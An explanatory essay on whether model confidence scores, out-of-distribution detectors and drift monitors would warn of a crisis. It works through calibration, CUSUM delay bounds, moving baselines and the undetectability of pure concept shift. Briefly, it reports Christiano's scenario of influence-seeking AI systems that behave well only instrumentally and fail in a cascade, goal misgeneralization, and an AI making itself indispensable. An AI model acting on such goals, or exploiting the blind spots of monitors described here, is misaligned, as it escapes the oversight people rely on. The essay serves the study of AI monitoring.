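# Whether AI uncertainty estimates and drift detectors would flag crisis conditions

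## The crisis scenario and the terms needed to assess it

A machine learning model that forecasts electricity demand, reads X-rays or blocks fraudulent payments learns its task from past data, and it can fail badly when new data stop resembling the old. A difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. To guard against it, some models attach a confidence to each answer, while separate monitors score how unusual single inputs are or compare recent data with older data. When confidence falls or a monitor flags a problem, the system can decline to answer, raise an alarm or hand the decision to a person. This is fairly easy to manage when only one system has problems at a time, but a pandemic, a blackout or a market collapse would bring unfamiliar conditions to a great many systems in the same week.

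Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described how such a week might go in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. In the second half, he imagines a society that has handed much of its business, law enforcement and administration to automated systems. Some of those systems seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour serves that aim. Eventually society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. He expects this failure to come during "some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A local shock causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failures worsen the shock, which pushes more systems outside their training distribution and causes them to fail too. Fear and collapsing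 incentives lead to human failures as well.

Christiano does not assign the story a probability. He writes that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely, and he said in a comment under the post that his median outcome was one in which people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Richard Ngo objected in another comment that the passage on the cascade is too vague about what the systems would be doing and does not distinguish recoverable shocks from unrecoverable ones. It is unclear, for example, whether AI would have to control armies or only basic infrastructure. The complaint seems fair, because the post gives no rate at which failure would spread and no way to tell a temporary crisis from a permanent catastrophe.

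Much of the debate in the comments on the post was about motive. Ngo thought that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would police one another. Wei Dai, another commenter, cited China's Warlord Era as a counterexample, because many military commanders broke away at about the same time without much coordination. But the cascade can also happen without any motive. A system receives inputs unlike its training data and makes mistakes, which change the inputs of the systems around it. Ordinary software could do this, and it is the part of the scenario that a warning device might interrupt.

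The hope for such a device predates the post. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that Christiano co-wrote, says that a model facing a new distribution should often perform well, and should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a human for help. In one of the paper's cautionary examples, an agent wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of power, and overloads the grid by sending more. The agent doesn't ask for help because its own estimates don't indicate that it needs any.

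Ten years later, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses much the same remedy, in which uncertainty triggers escalation to a human, as a way to limit action when confidence is inadequate. It also explains that agents, systems that act as well as predict, are an especially hard case because their actions change the environment that supplies their later inputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that training has already pushed a system towards good behaviour in common situations, so a monitor matters mainly in rare or shifted ones and has to be most reliable where there is least experience to build on. Many monitors are themselves learned models, and a crisis can take them outside their own training distributions too.

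### Shifts in inputs, in answers and in goals

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X), the mix of inputs X that a model receives, while P(Y|X), the right answer Y for a given input, stays the same. In the paper's example, a classifier that learned what dogs look like from pictures of dogs on grass is shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right answer is still "dog", but the classifier may get it wrong.

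Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. For example, a model might forecast electricity demand from the hour, temperature and humidity. Tamang and colleagues note that such models go wrong when renewable energy spreads. Once enough houses have solar panels, a hot, dry noon draws less power from the grid than it used to, even though the model's inputs are the same. Their survey also uses the term for the arrival of a class the model never learned, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on dogs and cats. The fox is easier for a monitor to detect because the input is also new.

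A crisis can bring both kinds of shift together. In a pandemic, people buy different things, and a purchase that once suggested fraud may now come from a worried household. The distinction matters for correcting a model as well as for detecting the shift. Several standard correction methods assume covariate shift only, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls that assumption very strong and untestable. Testing it would require the right answers for the new inputs, known as ground truth or labels, which are often not yet available during a crisis.

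Goal misgeneralization is a fault in what a system learned that a change in conditions exposes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as an agent keeping its capabilities in new conditions but pursuing the wrong goal. For instance, the agent still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place. Suppose a navigation app was trained to get drivers home in a town where the quickest route always began with the motorway, and it learned to reach the motorway instead. When a flood closes the motorway, the app still steers drivers expertly through the side streets, but it takes them to a submerged slip road.

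*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, in which the system simply acts incompetently. Incompetence tends to be noticeable, but a system that does the wrong thing well may show few signs of trouble, either in its own confidence score or to a human observer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) tightens the definition by requiring that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new conditions, and extends it beyond reinforcement learning (training by reward). Experiments have produced apparent cases, but *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that nobody can yet prove that such a system learned a different goal, and that outside the laboratory a wrong goal often leads to plain failure.

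### Calibration and the quality of an alarm

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. Suppose that a model makes ten forecasts, each at 90% confidence, and six of them turn out correct. The gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts forecasts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting every bin b by its share of all N forecasts:

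ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

With only those ten forecasts, there is one bin and the ECE is 0.30. Adding ten forecasts at 60% confidence, six of them correct, lowers the ECE to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15, even though the forecasts at 90% are as miscalibrated as before.

This kind of averaging can hide a crisis almost completely. If the ten bad forecasts are mixed with 990 ordinary ones, also made at 90% confidence, of which 891 are correct, the model is right 897 times in 1,000 and its ECE is 0.003. A yearly calibration report could therefore look excellent even if the year included a disastrous week. Good calibration is also weak evidence that forecasts are useful, since a forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated.

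AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. For a detector of unfamiliar inputs, the unfamiliar inputs are the positives. If two unfamiliar inputs score 0.8 and 0.5, and two familiar ones score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar input. The unfamiliar input scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

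That calculation uses no threshold, but a working alarm needs one. A threshold of 0.7 catches one of the two unfamiliar inputs and raises no false alarms, while lowering it to 0.4 catches both but also flags a familiar input. The false alarm rate is how often a detector fires when nothing relevant has changed. Even a 1% rate produces 100 false alarms a day in a system that handles 10,000 ordinary inputs daily. Staff who have to clear that many may check later alarms less carefully.

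Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between a change and the alarm. An experiment in *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) shows how to measure it. The experiment used a model trained to recognise nine of the ten handwritten digits and collected its confidences in 100 batches of 20. The missing digit could appear only after batch 50 (observation 1,000), so any alarm up to that point counts as false. An alarm at observation 1,140 would have a delay of 140 observations, or seven batches. Whether that is fast depends on how often observations arrive. A payments system might process 140 in a second, while a clinic for a rare disease might need a year.

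Making a detector more sensitive shortens the delay before it flags a real change, but also causes more false alarms.

### Confidence, OOD scores and drift detectors

People often treat three tools as one, though a system can have any of them without the others. The first is a model's confidence, which estimates how likely a single answer is to be right. That estimate comes from the same training that the new conditions have put in doubt. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings, did very poorly on noisy ones, and were often highly confident in their errors. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) notes more generally that unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce widely varying predictions, which a monitor can detect, but sometimes produce quite stable ones, which it cannot. According to *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals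 Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), newer systems such as AI agents also systematically overestimate their own success, and prompting them to argue against themselves reduces the bias without removing it.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score applies to a single input and does not measure whether the model's answer is right. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes OOD detection as a statistical test on one sample. The null hypothesis is that input x came from the training distribution P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution Q. The detector computes a number φ(x) and declares x out of distribution if φ(x) falls below a threshold k. The difficulty is choosing φ, because nobody can list the possible Qs in advance. Most research looks for new classes, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, and only some of it tries to detect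 covariate shift. A detector that reliably flags new classes may therefore miss familiar classes that look different, and a crisis is likely to contain many such inputs.

A drift detector compares a batch or stream of recent inputs with a baseline, the reference data that count as normal. The baseline may be fixed or may move forward over time. *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances* (2021) describes an inspection camera that freezes and keeps sending the same picture. The picture itself is normal, so a test on single inputs does not flag it. Only a monitor that examines the whole run can detect the abnormal repetition.

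The same paper shows the opposite error, in which a strict comparison can report drift when every picture is fine. Outdoor light varies with the hour, the weather and the season. A good baseline covers all of this variation, but one afternoon's pictures cover very little of it. Collecting data for longer would help but would delay the alarm. Detecting slow changes also requires many inputs, and *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) recommends judging several images together when their quality deteriorates gradually.

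Builders can combine uncertainty estimates and drift detectors by running the detector on a model's confidences, as in the digit experiment. This takes little compute and is often sensible, but the detector will miss strange inputs if the model's confidence on them stays high and steady.

### The chain of conditions

For the safeguard to help in a crisis, five things have to hold:

1. The crisis changes something that the system measures.
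2. The detector fires on that change.
3. It fires in time.
4. Someone, or something, can respond.
5. The response does not make matters worse.

All the conditions in this chain together are less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the five held 90% of the time, given the ones before it, all five would hold about 59% of the time. At 80% each, the figure drops to about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, but a safeguard can fail in this way even when its detector does well in tests.

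In the solar panel case, the warning process fails at the first step because the forecaster's only inputs are time, temperature and humidity, and none of them reflects the change. In other cases the data do change but the detector raises no alarm, perhaps because its designers set a high threshold to limit the number of alarms staff must handle. Whether a warning comes in time depends on how fast damage builds up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that asking a human may not be an option in time-critical situations.

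Deferral means passing a decision to a human, and it assumes that a human is free. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that a person in the loop can override a system manually, but that keeping one there can be prohibitively costly. Employers therefore have a reason to staff for the ordinary rate of requests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that effective oversight needs suitable technology and organisation as well as suitable people, and that the risks it has to reduce include those introduced by human intervention.

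If nobody is free, the system may abstain, which means refusing to answer or act. It then needs a fallback, the behaviour it adopts when it abstains or gets no reply. Doing nothing can be a bad fallback. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a self-driving car heading for a wall, where blocking the driving agent doesn't settle what the car should do instead. The paper extends the point to systems that steer companies or nations. Such a system might be making many stabilising adjustments, which would stop along with the harmful action. Handing over to a simpler, more trusted system may also fail if the more capable one has created a situation that the simpler one cannot manage. The paper suggests periodic drills with the fallback in charge, but it does so to address a different danger, that an AI system could make itself indispensable.

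An emergency mode avoids some of these difficulties because it does not depend on the detector. It is a set of operating rules that someone outside the system switches on by declaring an emergency, so that person must notice the emergency and be willing to declare it.

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Theory applies to the early conditions. A proof can establish that some changes leave no trace in the inputs, or that no detector can be both very fast and very rarely wrong, but it cannot identify which changes the next crisis will bring. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the shift and know when it begins, so they can measure AUROC, false alarms and delay exactly, but only for that shift. Replaying pandemic data through a detector tests it on a real shift, but nobody had to act on those alarms, and the analysts knew beforehand that there was something to find.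 Records of deployed systems can show what actually alerted the operators, whether a detector or a customer complaint, but they are weakest on failures that nobody noticed. Evidence about response and harm comes mostly from occasions when many systems stopped or requested help at the same time, as in the San Francisco blackout of 2025.

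## Theory: what a monitor can learn from inputs alone

A monitor that receives only a model's inputs and outputs cannot detect pure concept shift, in which the right answers change while the inputs stay as they were. The proof takes four steps:

1. The model computes its outputs, including its confidence, from its inputs.
2. The monitor computes a score from those inputs and outputs, perhaps with some random numbers of its own. The score therefore depends only on the inputs and on chance.
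3. If a run of inputs has the same distribution before and after the change, so does the score.
4. The alarm fires when the score passes a threshold, so it fires with the same probability before and after. Before the change, that probability was the false alarm rate.

More data, a better score or a second model would not help, because these are all calculations on the same inputs. The argument requires the distribution of the whole sequence of inputs to stay the same, which is not true of the frozen inspection camera's pictures. It also assumes that the monitor receives no outcomes by another route, such as a doctor's corrections.

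Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients a week and uses a model to predict which of them will need intensive care. The model's only inputs are whether a patient has a fever and whether they have a cough. A new virus then replaces the old one, causing the same mix of symptoms but four times the risk of needing intensive care.

| Symptoms | Patients | Old risk | Old admissions | New risk | New admissions |
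|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 300 | 4% | 12 | 16% | 48 |
| Fever only | 200 | 2% | 4 | 8% | 16 |
| Cough only | 400 | 1% | 4 | 4% | 16 |
| Neither | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 8% | 80 |

The model keeps forecasting 20 admissions a week while 80 patients need a bed. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when more than 324 of the 1,000 patients have both symptoms. This happens by chance in about 5% of ordinary weeks, and also in about 5% of weeks with the new virus. The model's predicted risks don't change either, so a monitor of its confidence would do no better.

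### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that when the inputs change, an operator cannot work out from them how accurate the model still is without further assumptions. Even someone who knew the old data perfectly, including the labels, and the exact distribution of the new inputs could identify an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if that knowledge, together with assumptions about the shift, determined the right answers for the new inputs. Estimating the accuracy is therefore as hard in general as finding the best possible model for the new conditions.

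A clinic can stand in for the two bell curves in their example. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past patients were infected, and 160 of those had a fever, as did 80 of the 800 uninfected. A classifier that labels every patient with a fever as infected was right 88% of the time. Later, the share of patients with a fever rises from 24% to 45%. Under covariate shift, more patients have a fever, but those with and without one are as likely to be infected as before. About 329 in every 1,000 patients are then infected, and the classifier is right 82% of the time. Under label shift, the infection has become more common, but infected and uninfected people show the same symptoms as before. Then 500 in every 1,000 are infected, and the classifier is right 85% of the time. A hospital would want to know which explanation is true, but both fit the new inputs equally well.

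Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence. If a model is wrong on 12% of labelled examples held back from training, the method sets a confidence threshold that 12% of those examples fall below. It then estimates the error rate on new inputs as the share that fall below the same threshold. In their experiments, its estimates were usually two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. On Living-17, a benchmark built from ImageNet's picture categories, one version's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4.2 percentage points when the shifted pictures showed the same subgroups as the training data, and by 11.4 points when they showed new subgroups. In the intensive care example, the method would miss the deterioration entirely, because the share of patients below the threshold wouldn't change.

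Estimating a different quantity does not avoid the problem. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) imagines a classifier of lung X-rays during a pandemic. Its users would want calibrated confidences, the share of patients infected and the classifier's accuracy under the new conditions. Moreo proves that a perfect method for estimating any one of these could also be used to estimate the other two. Practical methods for all three depend on which kind of shift the user assumes.

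### When a detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection has the more modest aim of recognising unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when a detector can learn to do this from familiar examples alone in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable level as training data increase, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

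The task is not learnable if every possible pair is under consideration. One obstacle is that the two populations can overlap. A patient with a fever might belong to the ordinary winter population or to a new outbreak, so either decision will be wrong for one of the two groups. The best compromise depends on how common outbreak patients are, and the training data contain none.

Fang and colleagues show that, even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap, the general task is learnable for detectors built from fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. When the inputs are bounded and the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly optimal on the familiar data and on every permitted unfamiliar distribution at once. One learnable case is detecting images that differ clearly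 from the training set in both content and style. They conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found such results hard to reconcile with detectors' reasonable performance on benchmarks. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that a learner may take as many examples as a particular problem needs, with no limit fixed in advance. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between the distributions did not guarantee learnability, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of distributions. This disproved a conjecture from the earlier work.

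Detection is easier if there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, meaning that every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from anything the familiar distribution can produce. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it rejects very few familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, one can calculate beforehand how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees without a gap if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap and one of them has a smooth density.

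A thermometer that switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit creates a gap of this kind, since a reading of 37 becomes about 99. A new respiratory virus probably doesn't, because infected patients have temperatures that the clinic sees every winter. The guarantees are therefore more useful against broken equipment than against an outbreak.

### Why high likelihood does not mean familiarity

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can assign a likelihood to any input. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that a variety of deep generative models fail to separate familiar from unfamiliar data by likelihood, and can even give the unfamiliar data higher likelihoods. A standard test case pairs CIFAR-10, small photographs of animals and vehicles, with SVHN, photographs of house numbers.

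A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with 60 heads that one of them turns up about 8% of the time, while 100 heads practically never happens. Anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin, but a rule that flags only low likelihoods would not flag it.

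Sequences with roughly 60 heads form the coin's typical set, the region where nearly all of its output falls. The 2019 paper proposes testing whether inputs fall in a model's typical set, which would flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. The test succeeded in many of the difficult cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models. Other researchers tried training an additional network on distorted images that stood in for unfamiliar ones. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that this method also fails on certain datasets.

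### Testing whether models disagree

A monitor can learn more from inputs under extra assumptions, for example that the right answer for each input has not changed. Many models may fit the old data equally well, and wherever two of them disagree about a new input, at least one is wrong. If they disagree much more often on new inputs than they did on old ones, the old data probably don't determine the right answers for the new inputs.

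Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works in three stages:

1. **Train.** A neural network learns the task from labelled data, but its last layer produces a probability distribution over the scores for each class instead of one fixed set of scores. The average prediction serves as the model's answer, and random draws from the distribution act as alternative models.
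2. **Calibrate.** The monitor takes a batch of familiar inputs, without labels, and draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions. It calculates how often each set differs from the model's answers and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much disagreement is normal.
3. **Deploy.** The monitor makes the same calculation on a batch of new inputs. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, it raises an alarm if the result is at least as high as the 90th percentile from calibration.

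For instance, if 90% of the familiar batches had a maximum disagreement below 18%, a new batch at 25% would trigger the alarm. Once the model is in use, the alarm works without the training data or new labels.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to make models worse: heart disease records from hospitals outside the training set, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from a different hospital. The table gives the average share of batches that triggered an alarm.

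| Shifted data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 38% | 25% | 69% | 93% | 99% |
| New CIFAR-10 pictures | 40% | 45% | 74% | 91% | 99% |
| Tissue slides | 89% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Results were erratic for small batches, with a standard deviation between runs of 33 percentage points for heart disease records in batches of 50. The averages may also overstate the method's performance, because the researchers counted only runs whose false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%. They also chose settings partly for their high detection rate, which can be measured only with examples of a harmful shift. An operator could check the false alarm rate before a crisis, but would have to guess what the harmful shift would look like.

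The same team applied D3M to a model that predicts death within 14 days of hospital admission. They trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, then mixed in more and more patients aged 85 and over. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other monitors tested all raised alarms. The death rate was 0.82% in the younger group and 7.82% in the older one, a bigger difference than in the intensive care example, but here the monitors could detect the change from the patients' ages and medical records.

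The theory behind D3M assumes no concept shift, meaning that the right answer for a given input stays the same. Under that assumption, it shows that if a model has become less accurate, some alternative that did well on the old data must disagree with the model more often on the new data. The true rule is one such alternative, provided that it belongs to the class of models under consideration. In the intensive care example, the new virus would not change how often the alternatives disagree with the model.

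The converse claim, that more disagreement means more errors, has weaker support. The lemma behind it assumes that the probability of any event differs by at most κ between the old and new inputs. It also requires disagreement between the model and an alternative to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate on the old data. But disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can rise by at most κ. No real shift can meet both conditions, so the case for believing an alarm depends on the experiments.

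Nguyen and colleagues also identify a kind of shift that an idealised D3M would miss however many inputs it received. The monitor tracks only the largest disagreement between the model and any alternative, which may already be high on familiar data. Suppose one alternative disagrees with the model on 6% of old inputs, and no alternative disagrees on more than 5% of new ones. Another alternative's disagreement might have risen from 1% to 5%, which counts as a harmful shift under the theory, but the maximum has fallen, so the alarm is no more likely than usual. Training a more accurate model makes this less likely, because alternatives must match its accuracy and so have less room to disagree with it on familiar data.

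Another weakness in practice is that the models being compared can make the same mistakes. D3M's alternative models differ only in the last layer, and its team acknowledges that these models mostly agree with the average prediction. If the earlier layers rely on a misleading feature, all the alternatives will too. Training separate models does not necessarily solve this. Garg and colleagues tested a method that estimates the error of two separately trained networks from how often they disagree. On the new subgroups in Living-17, its estimates were off by an average of 23.5 percentage points.

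### Crises that leave a trace

Real crises seldom leave every measured input unchanged, which limits the impossibility argument in practice. A dangerous new virus would probably change the number of patients at a clinic or their ages. In the hospital records that Nguyen and colleagues used, the number of patients fell from 18,601 in the second half of 2019 to 15,575 in the first half of 2020. A monitor can track patient numbers and ages even if the model doesn't use them.

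Whether a concept shift is pure therefore depends on what the system measures. If the new virus lowers patients' blood oxygen, the inputs will change at a clinic that records oxygen levels but not at one that records only fever and cough. Adding measurements is probably the most direct way to make the impossibility result apply less often, though a crisis can also make records less informative, as when payment relief keeps missed payments out of credit scores.

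But even when the alarm detects a change, the clinic may learn little about the damage. Suppose the new virus raises the number of patients with both symptoms from 300 to 330 and lowers the number with neither from 100 to 70. The alarm set at 324 now goes off in about 64% of weeks, up from 5%. The model raises its forecast from 20 admissions to 21, while the true figure is about 85. A harmless cold that produced the same symptoms would set off the alarm just as often, so the clinic would need test results or outcomes to tell the two apart.

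## Theory: how fast a change can be detected, and how moving baselines hide slow ones

Even when a change appears in a system's inputs, detecting it takes time because ordinary data vary too. Ten busy days in a row at a clinic probably reflect a real change, but one could easily be chance. Sequential change detection, a branch of statistics, studies how long a monitor must wait to tell a real change from chance, given how many false alarms its operators will accept.

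The oldest method, the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, raises an alarm when the latest observation falls outside set limits. It can be very slow to detect small changes because it ignores earlier observations (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which Page also introduced for industrial quality control, adds up evidence from successive observations.

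### The CUSUM procedure

CUSUM needs a distribution f₀ for normal data and a distribution f₁ for data after the change. Each new observation x receives a score ℓ(x) = log(f₁(x) / f₀(x)), using natural logarithms. The score is positive if x is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely before. The monitor keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + ℓ(x_n)), starting from W₀ = 0

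It raises an alarm when W passes a threshold h. Without the floor at zero, W would sink during a long quiet period, and a real change would first have to raise it back to zero, which would delay the alarm.

Suppose a measurement normally has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor watches for a rise in the average to 1. The score is then ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. If the next four observations are 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6, none of which would look unusual alone, the total after each one is 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4.

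The designer has to choose f₁ in advance, and nobody knows how large the next crisis will be. If the average in this example rises only to 0.1, the total loses 0.4 per observation on average and keeps falling back to zero. A CUSUM designed for small changes would detect this rise but would be slower to detect large changes.

### How long detection takes

Let γ be the average number of observations between false alarms. Setting h = log γ guarantees that false alarms are at least that rare. The average delay in detecting a real change is then approximately

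delay ≈ log γ / I

where I is the average score per observation after the change. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much information each observation carries about the change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, gives his result that no procedure can achieve a shorter worst-case delay than this as false alarms become ever rarer. CUSUM achieves it, so a cleverer algorithm working on the same data could not do much better. The proof assumes independent observations and known distributions, which makes it optimistic about real data.

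For a shift of d standard deviations in a normal distribution, I = d²/2. With one false alarm per 1,000 observations, log γ is 6.9. A shift of one standard deviation then takes about 6.9 / 0.5 = 14 observations to detect, and a shift a tenth that size takes about 6.9 / 0.005 = 1,400, a hundred times as many.

The second figure, 1,400 observations, is too high to be a literal forecast, since it exceeds the average time between false alarms. The formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are very rare. For such a small shift, a threshold of 6.9 is much stricter than necessary and would produce a false alarm only about once in 220,000 observations. A threshold of about 2 would produce one about every 1,000 observations and reduce the average delay to roughly 250.

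Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated this case in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, using a threshold of 2 and introducing the shift at observation 500. In the single run they show, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

The formula also implies the impossibility result for pure concept shift. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, every score is zero, so I is zero and the delay is infinite. In the earlier clinic example, when the new virus also made fever with cough slightly more common, each patient provides about 0.0065 units of information. With one false alarm a year, or one per 52,000 patients, CUSUM would need at most about 1,700 patients, or 12 days, to detect the change. That warning would be useful, but admissions would have been running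 at four times the forecast until it came.

The delay depends on the logarithm of γ, so cutting false alarms from one per 1,000 observations to one per million only doubles it. Whether the longer delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime. Halme and Koivunen note that the harm from delay may multiply where a change triggers a cascade of events, as in healthcare or a power grid. For such cases they describe a version of CUSUM, due to Poor, that adds a constant to the total at every step and minimises a penalty that grows exponentially with delay. This version is still limited by the information in the observations.

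### Running many monitors

An organisation with 1,000 monitors, each giving one false alarm per 1,000 observations, would receive one false alarm per observation period on average. To reduce that to one per 1,000 periods across all monitors, each monitor would have to average a million observations between false alarms. This raises the threshold from 6.9 to 13.8, and the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 14 observations to 28.

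Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that any set of monitors with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one when nothing has changed. Every change reported at that moment will be false, however rare such alarms are, which is a problem for staff who act on the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting errors relative to the expected length of monitoring, so an operator who monitors for longer accepts more of them. One of their procedures applies the same threshold to every stream, while another lowers the threshold for the remaining streams when several show strong evidence of change.

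The second procedure suits a crisis, since many streams would be changing together. Pooling them can greatly shorten the delay if they are otherwise independent. If 100 streams each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the information per period is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, the same as for one stream that shifts by a whole standard deviation. The formula then gives a delay of 14 periods instead of 1,400. Dandapanthula and Ramdas caution that working out which streams changed can take more evidence than raising a general alarm. Pooling also requires somebody to receive all 100 streams, and hospitals, banks and grid operators don't normally send their monitoring data to the same place. Holidays and weather also affect data from all of them, so a pooled monitor would have to allow for ordinary days when many streams move at once.

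### How a moving baseline follows a rise

All these calculations assume that f₀ stays fixed. In practice, designers often re-estimate it from recent data, so the monitor compares today with last week instead of last year. A slow deterioration then becomes part of the baseline.

Suppose a daily measurement starts to rise by b a day, and the baseline is its average over the previous seven days. The middle of that window is four days ago, so the measurement settles at 4b above the baseline. If the seven-day window skips the two most recent days, its middle is six days ago and the gap is 6b. The gap is smaller at first, while part of the window predates the rise, and then stays constant however long the steady rise lasts.

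The table shows the gap for a rise of 0.2 standard deviations a day, ignoring random variation.

| Day of the rise | Gap from a fixed baseline | Gap from the previous 7 days | Gap from 7 days, leaving out the latest 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off after about 15 days with the fixed baseline. With either moving baseline, the rise alone never sets it off, though random variation occasionally would. If daily readings vary independently around the trend, the rise increases the share of days with an alarm from about one in 400 to one in 50 for the baseline ending yesterday, and to one in 22 for the baseline with a gap. These alarms don't become more frequent as the situation gets worse. After 100 days the measurement is 20 standard deviations above its old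 level, and most days still have no alarm with either moving baseline.

Accumulating the gaps helps detect this rise. The CUSUM from the earlier example, with a threshold of 6.9, would detect it on about day 11 with a fixed baseline and on about day 27 with a baseline of the previous seven days. But the CUSUM adds to its total only when the gap exceeds 0.5, and with the moving baseline, a rise slower than 0.125 standard deviations a day never produces a gap that large.

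### EARS and its seven-day baselines

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), uses baselines of these two kinds. Health departments have used it to monitor daily counts, such as the number of emergency patients with flu-like symptoms. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) describes its methods. The C1 method subtracts the average of the previous seven days from today's count, divides by the standard deviation of those seven days, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds 3. C2 does the same with the seven days ending three days ago.

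Researchers differ on what to call these methods. In *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, the CDC's Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) describe them as CUSUM calculations whose threshold reduces to the mean plus three standard deviations. Fricker and colleagues reply that C1 and C2 are Shewhart charts, which is correct in the sense that matters here, because neither carries evidence over from one day to the next. EARS software conventionally uses an alarm level of 2, but *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks* explains that this amounts to the same three standard deviations.

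C1 and C2 each calculate their average and standard deviation from the same seven days, so a rise increases both the average and the standard deviation that the score is divided by. Seven points on a straight line that climbs by b a day have a standard deviation of 2.16b. Once the rise fills the window, the trend alone cannot produce a score above 4b / 2.16b = 1.85 on C1 or 6b / 2.16b = 2.78 on C2, however steep the line is. A steep rise therefore has to set off the alarm in its first few days.

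Epidemics often accelerate, which makes them easier to detect. If cases double every week and make up most of the count, C1 scores about 2.1 and C2 about 3.6, so only C2 raises an alarm. A third method, C3, adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeded 1 on each of the last three days and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 2. C3 is more sensitive than the other two, but a rise of 0.2 standard deviations a day adds only about 0.6 to its total, ignoring random variation.

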